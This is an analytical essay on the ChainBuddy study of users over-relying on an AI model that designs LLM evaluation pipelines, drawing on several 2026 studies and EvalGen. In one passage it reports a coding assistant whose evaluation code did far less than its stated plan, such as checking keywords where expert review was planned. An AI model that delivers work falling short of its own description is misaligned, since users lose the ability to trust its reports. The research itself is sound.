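In an experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected to use AI on 33% of the tasks but used it on 47%. The experiment found no evidence that this saved time or effort, so some of that use was probably pointless. Heavy use would count as over-reliance only if people accepted wrong answers.

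People can also misjudge work they did without AI, for instance by overrating a pipeline they built by hand. Someone who has seen ChainBuddy's answer may reuse its structure later, which is harmful only if the structure doesn't suit the new problem.

The warning about over-reliance rests on three claims: ChainBuddy sometimes builds a poor pipeline that still runs, users leave most of its work unchanged, and they often cannot tell when a pipeline is poor. All three must hold, because leaving the pipelines alone would do no harm if they were always good, and users could fix the bad ones if they reliably noticed them.

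### A pipeline can run and still be a poor test

Zhang and Arawjo imagine a user who asks for a test of gender bias in LLMs. ChainBuddy usually adds an identity such as male, female or non-binary to the prompt and checks whether this changes how often the model solves a maths problem. Published benchmarks use the same approach, so the test is legitimate.

It also misses many forms of gender bias. A model could solve the problem equally well every time and still write weaker job references for women, or make nurses female and engineers male by default in its stories. Its answers might change with a woman's name but not with the word "female". The user would see three bars of equal height and could easily conclude that the model was unbiased.

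Zhang and Arawjo add that ChainBuddy does not help users extend such a test, weigh it against alternatives or avoid misreading random noise. Suppose a model solves the problem 80% of the time regardless of the identity, and the pipeline collects ten answers for each of the three identities. About a third of the time, the chart will show a gap of at least 30 percentage points between the best and worst results by chance alone.

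ChainBuddy can build other tests of bias if the user asks for them. One of the 27 requests in the technical evaluation was to have a model describe jobs while varying only details such as gender and ethnicity, and the two experts gave the resulting pipeline a 4 and a 3. Arawjo, who wrote that request, already knew what he wanted to test, whereas a user who types only "gender bias" leaves the assistant to choose what to test.

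One objection is that ChainBuddy ran on models from 2024, and AI has since become much better at designing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models plan experiments on eight AI research tasks while a separate coding agent ran them. They compared each model with the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, reaching the same scores with less than half the computing time.

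However, those tasks came with a clear score to improve, and a ChainBuddy user often has none. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the baseline to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant, and the experts had access to the scoring method, which put the model at a disadvantage in the comparison. The test sets that the models built for themselves in almost every run are more informative. Those built by the older Claude Opus 4.5 often predicted the real scores poorly.

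Other studies from 2026 also suggest that choosing what to measure remains difficult for AI. In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents up to 16 hours to build cheap substitutes that would rank models in the same order as two expensive coding benchmarks. The best of the ten substitutes put 69% of pairs of models in the right order, and five of the ten got fewer than half right, counting ties as errors. But imitating a long coding benchmark with short tasks is much harder than comparing two tweet prompts, so the same agents would probably do better on a typical ChainBuddy request.

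Newer systems have evaluator faults much like those experts found in ChainBuddy's pipelines. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked a coding assistant to write evaluations for 20 AI agents. Of the evaluations it planned and then coded, only 30% ran and gave meaningful results on the first attempt. Some of the code did much less than planned. For a career adviser, the plan called for expert review on a scale from 1 to 5, but the code just looked for keywords. For a trip planner, the code gave "the museum was closed" the same score as a detailed plan for a visit.

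Written guidance on designing evaluations, together with up-to-date software documentation, raised the success rate to 65%. This improvement suggests that much of the problem was missing know-how. The assistant used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken.

Models may also keep suggesting the same obvious test, as ChainBuddy did for gender bias. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six recent models propose 415 experiments based on seven new research papers. A model that had seen only the papers also listed 44% of these experiments as obvious follow-ups. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same check first, whether they worked alone or in teams. AI judges still rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. An obvious experiment is therefore often a good one, and is a problem mainly when the user treats it as the whole answer.

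The claim that a pipeline can run and still be a poor test therefore holds up well, although a current model would probably make fewer outright mistakes than ChainBuddy did. Random noise also remains a weak point for models. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another recent model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

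### Most users changed little

Zhang and Arawjo watched screen recordings of the 12 participants and found that they edited the generated pipelines in three ways. Eight people made only minimal edits, such as changing an input value, and kept the overall structure. Others rewrote the prompts and input data within the same structure. At least four extended the structure. The same person could take different approaches at different times.

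In the set task, seven people relied on the assistant with minimal editing, compared with three in the free exploration that followed. Only one person in the set task edited the sample data that ChainBuddy wrote. Another participant said approvingly that with the assistant they "did not need to think [about] anything".

Leaving a pipeline alone is sensible when the pipeline is good, and 11 of the 12 assisted pipelines made the comparison that the task required. Zhang and Arawjo had also told participants to set up a pipeline that could find the best prompt, and that they didn't need to find the prompt itself. In four cases, the chat with the assistant took about five minutes or more of the 12 available, which left less time for editing.

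Participants also checked more with the assistant than without it. Half of them ran evaluators and looked at the results when they had the assistant, compared with one person who did so without it. But the other half did not run an evaluator, so they could not see how it scored real answers, and experts found more faults in ChainBuddy's evaluators than in any other part of its work.

The drop from seven people to three in free exploration suggests that people edit more when working on their own question. But some of the drop may reflect fewer people using the assistant, since ChainBuddy was optional in that part of the session and at least two people built on its earlier pipeline instead of asking for a new one.

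Judging whether users over-relied on the assistant requires comparing how they edited good and bad pipelines, not just counting edits. Users who rely on it appropriately should leave good pipelines mostly alone and change bad ones, whereas users who over-rely would treat both alike. Only one of the 12 pipelines failed to meet the main requirement, so the study has almost no data on how users treat bad ones.

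### Whether users can spot a bad pipeline

The paper's only direct evidence of over-reliance is the one assisted pipeline that did not compare two prompts. Zhang and Arawjo conclude that its user was "evidently not able to identify and fix" ChainBuddy's mistake.

The person may instead have noticed the fault and run out of time, or decided that one prompt was enough. A single case is also weak evidence of how often users miss faults. Even if users caught nine out of ten bad pipelines, a study with only one bad pipeline would have a one in ten chance of recording a miss.

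Zhang and Arawjo also cite the gap between how participants and experts judged the work, which they liken to the Dunning-Kruger effect. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that in Kruger and Dunning's original 1999 study, the bottom quarter of students placed themselves at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high.

The comparison is weak evidence of over-reliance, because the work that participants overrated was mostly their own. Most of the unassisted pipelines lacked the required comparison, and participants had built them themselves. This bears on over-reliance only indirectly. Someone who does not notice that their own pipeline lacks a comparison might plausibly miss the same problem in ChainBuddy's pipeline, but people can be more critical of a machine's work than of their own. The study did not test whether participants who missed the problem in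 their own pipelines would also miss it in ChainBuddy's.

The paper also doesn't compare each person's self-rating with the experts' rating of that person's pipeline. The Dunning-Kruger effect is that the individuals who perform worst overestimate themselves most, and averages for the two conditions cannot show whether this happened. The two ratings also measured different things, since participants said how successful they felt and experts judged how well a pipeline met the requirements. A newcomer who gets a pipeline running in 12 minutes may reasonably feel successful even if it misses some requirements.

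Part of the Dunning-Kruger effect may also be a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 62nd percentile, whatever their skill. The bottom quarter of scorers average about the 12th percentile, so they overestimate themselves by 50 points. The top quarter average about the 88th, so they underestimate themselves by 26. This looks like the Dunning-Kruger effect, even though the lowest scorers know no less about their own standing than anyone else. Luck exaggerates the pattern, because some people in the bottom quarter scored below their usual level. Neither the artefact nor luck explains the gap that Zhang and Arawjo found, because that gap is between two conditions, but they make the Dunning-Kruger effect a less convincing explanation for it.

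Later studies of how people judge their own performance with AI help have had mixed results. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) discusses an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an LLM. They scored about three points above the test's norm but overestimated their scores by about four points. Weak performers did not overestimate themselves much more than strong ones did, so the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern mostly disappeared. Because the experiment compared participants with a norm rather than a randomly assigned group working without AI, these figures do not show how much of the overestimate the AI caused.

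*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) includes a group without AI and reports the opposite error. Its 704 participants were in five groups: one without AI, one with AI alone, and three with added feedback on their self-assessment, rewards for effort, or both. They predicted their scores on a final test, and each prediction could be off by up to six points in either direction. On average, every group scored higher than it had predicted, by 0.93 points without AI and 0.53 with AI alone. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

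In the same study, people were usually more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, and again the groups did not differ significantly. This is some evidence that AI help does not generally destroy people's sense of when they are right. But neither study tested whether people can find a fault in an experiment that an AI designed, which is quite different from predicting a test score.

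The LSAT result supports a general concern about overconfidence with AI, but people in that study overrated work they had done with AI, while participants in Zhang and Arawjo's ChainBuddy study mainly overrated work they had done without it. Zhang and Arawjo's claim that users cannot reliably spot a bad pipeline is therefore plausible but has little direct support.

### Learning from the assistant or copying it

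Three participants said ChainBuddy influenced them even after they stopped using it. One, who used it for the first task but not the second, said that it "kind of taught me how to do it". Another did not use it in free exploration because the structure they had in mind was similar to the last one ChainBuddy had generated. A third built on the pipeline that ChainBuddy had made for the second task.

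Zhang and Arawjo present these remarks as concerns about bias, but they could equally describe learning. Both assigned tasks required participants to compare prompts, so a structure that worked for one would work for the other. The participant who said that ChainBuddy had taught them was the only one to edit its sample data and was among those who extended its structure, which suggests that they did not simply accept whatever the assistant produced.

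The structure may have come from the opening tutorial, where everyone had built a similar pipeline, rather than from ChainBuddy. People also used more types of node in their second task, regardless of which condition came first, so some of the assistant's apparent influence may be due to practice with ChainForge.

One could test for learning by comparing the unassisted pipelines of the six people who had already used ChainBuddy with those of the six who had not, but the paper does not report this comparison. A test for bias would need a problem that the familiar structure does not fit. For example, someone who has learned to compare prompts on a few paragraphs might use the same layout to look for gender bias, and the influence would be harmful because that task needs many scenarios and only one prompt.

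### Possible remedies

Zhang and Arawjo ask how an assistant could teach people the interface without narrowing their thinking. They mention variation theory, which holds that people learn something better by comparing different versions of it. For the gender-bias request, ChainBuddy could offer the maths test alongside a test of job references and a test of stories about nurses and engineers, with a sentence on what each would miss. Users who picked the maths test would then still know it was only one option.

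They did not build or test this, and it could fail if models tend to think of the same obvious experiments, because the alternatives may then be too alike to teach users anything. Users would also still have to choose between them. They could ask the model for a recommendation, but Kanke found no evidence that models' top choices were better than the experiments they had written down first. Reading three proposals also takes effort, and some ChainBuddy users already found its questions excessive.

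A second approach has people judge some outputs before they trust the scores. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues describe EvalGen, an extension of ChainForge that works this way. EvalGen proposes criteria for scoring a prompt's outputs, and the user can edit, delete or add criteria. An LLM then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an LLM scorer. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of the outputs as good or bad.

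EvalGen uses these grades to choose between the candidate checks. It measures each check's coverage, which is the share of bad outputs it fails, and its false failure rate, which is the share of good outputs it fails. Suppose a developer marks four tweets as bad and six as good. One check fails three of the bad tweets and one of the good ones, so its coverage is 75% and its false failure rate is 17%. Another fails all four bad tweets but also four of the good ones, so its coverage is 100% and its false failure rate is 67%. The first check is usually the better choice, although the second might suit someone who must not let a bad tweet through. A final report shows how closely the chosen checks agree with the user's grades.

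Grading outputs gives the user a concrete way to address faulty evaluators. Judging whether a tweet is good is much easier than finding the error in a Python function. However, the grades are a rough signal, because a grade of "bad" does not show which criterion the tweet failed. The user also grades only a sample, since grading everything would make the evaluator unnecessary.

Shankar and colleagues tried EvalGen with nine people who used LLMs in their jobs and saw the criteria drift described earlier, in which people needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their criteria. Some participants went back and changed their earlier grades. Even those who graded outputs before seeing any criteria kept refining their criteria as they graded more.

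The study had only nine participants, but its finding is a good reason to show users real outputs early. The prototype offered three ways to begin, one of which was to grade at least five outputs. The public version in ChainForge asks users for feedback on a few responses first, which fits the finding. ChainBuddy writes its evaluators before users see any outputs, so users have to revise them after the first run.

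Some newer tools still start with the evaluator. In September 2026 the consultant Hamel Husain used conversations from an assistant for renting flats to test an Anthropic tool that builds evaluations. Husain (2026) writes in *Claude's new auto eval tool* that it suggested several possible failures and asked him to choose one before he had read any conversations. Later it showed him total counts and asked whether he would have scored any case differently, but didn't give him enough information to answer. He was also impressed by how well it found real problems in the data. Husain has a stake in the matter, since he teaches a course on evaluation and publishes his own tools for it with Shankar, but criteria drift does make the order of steps he describes risky.

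Grading outputs helps when a pipeline measures them badly, but it can't fix a pipeline that tests the wrong thing. In the gender-bias example, a user could grade every maths answer correctly and end up with a perfect evaluator, but the test would still not measure bias in job references. The user would need to see other possible tests or ask someone who knows the subject.
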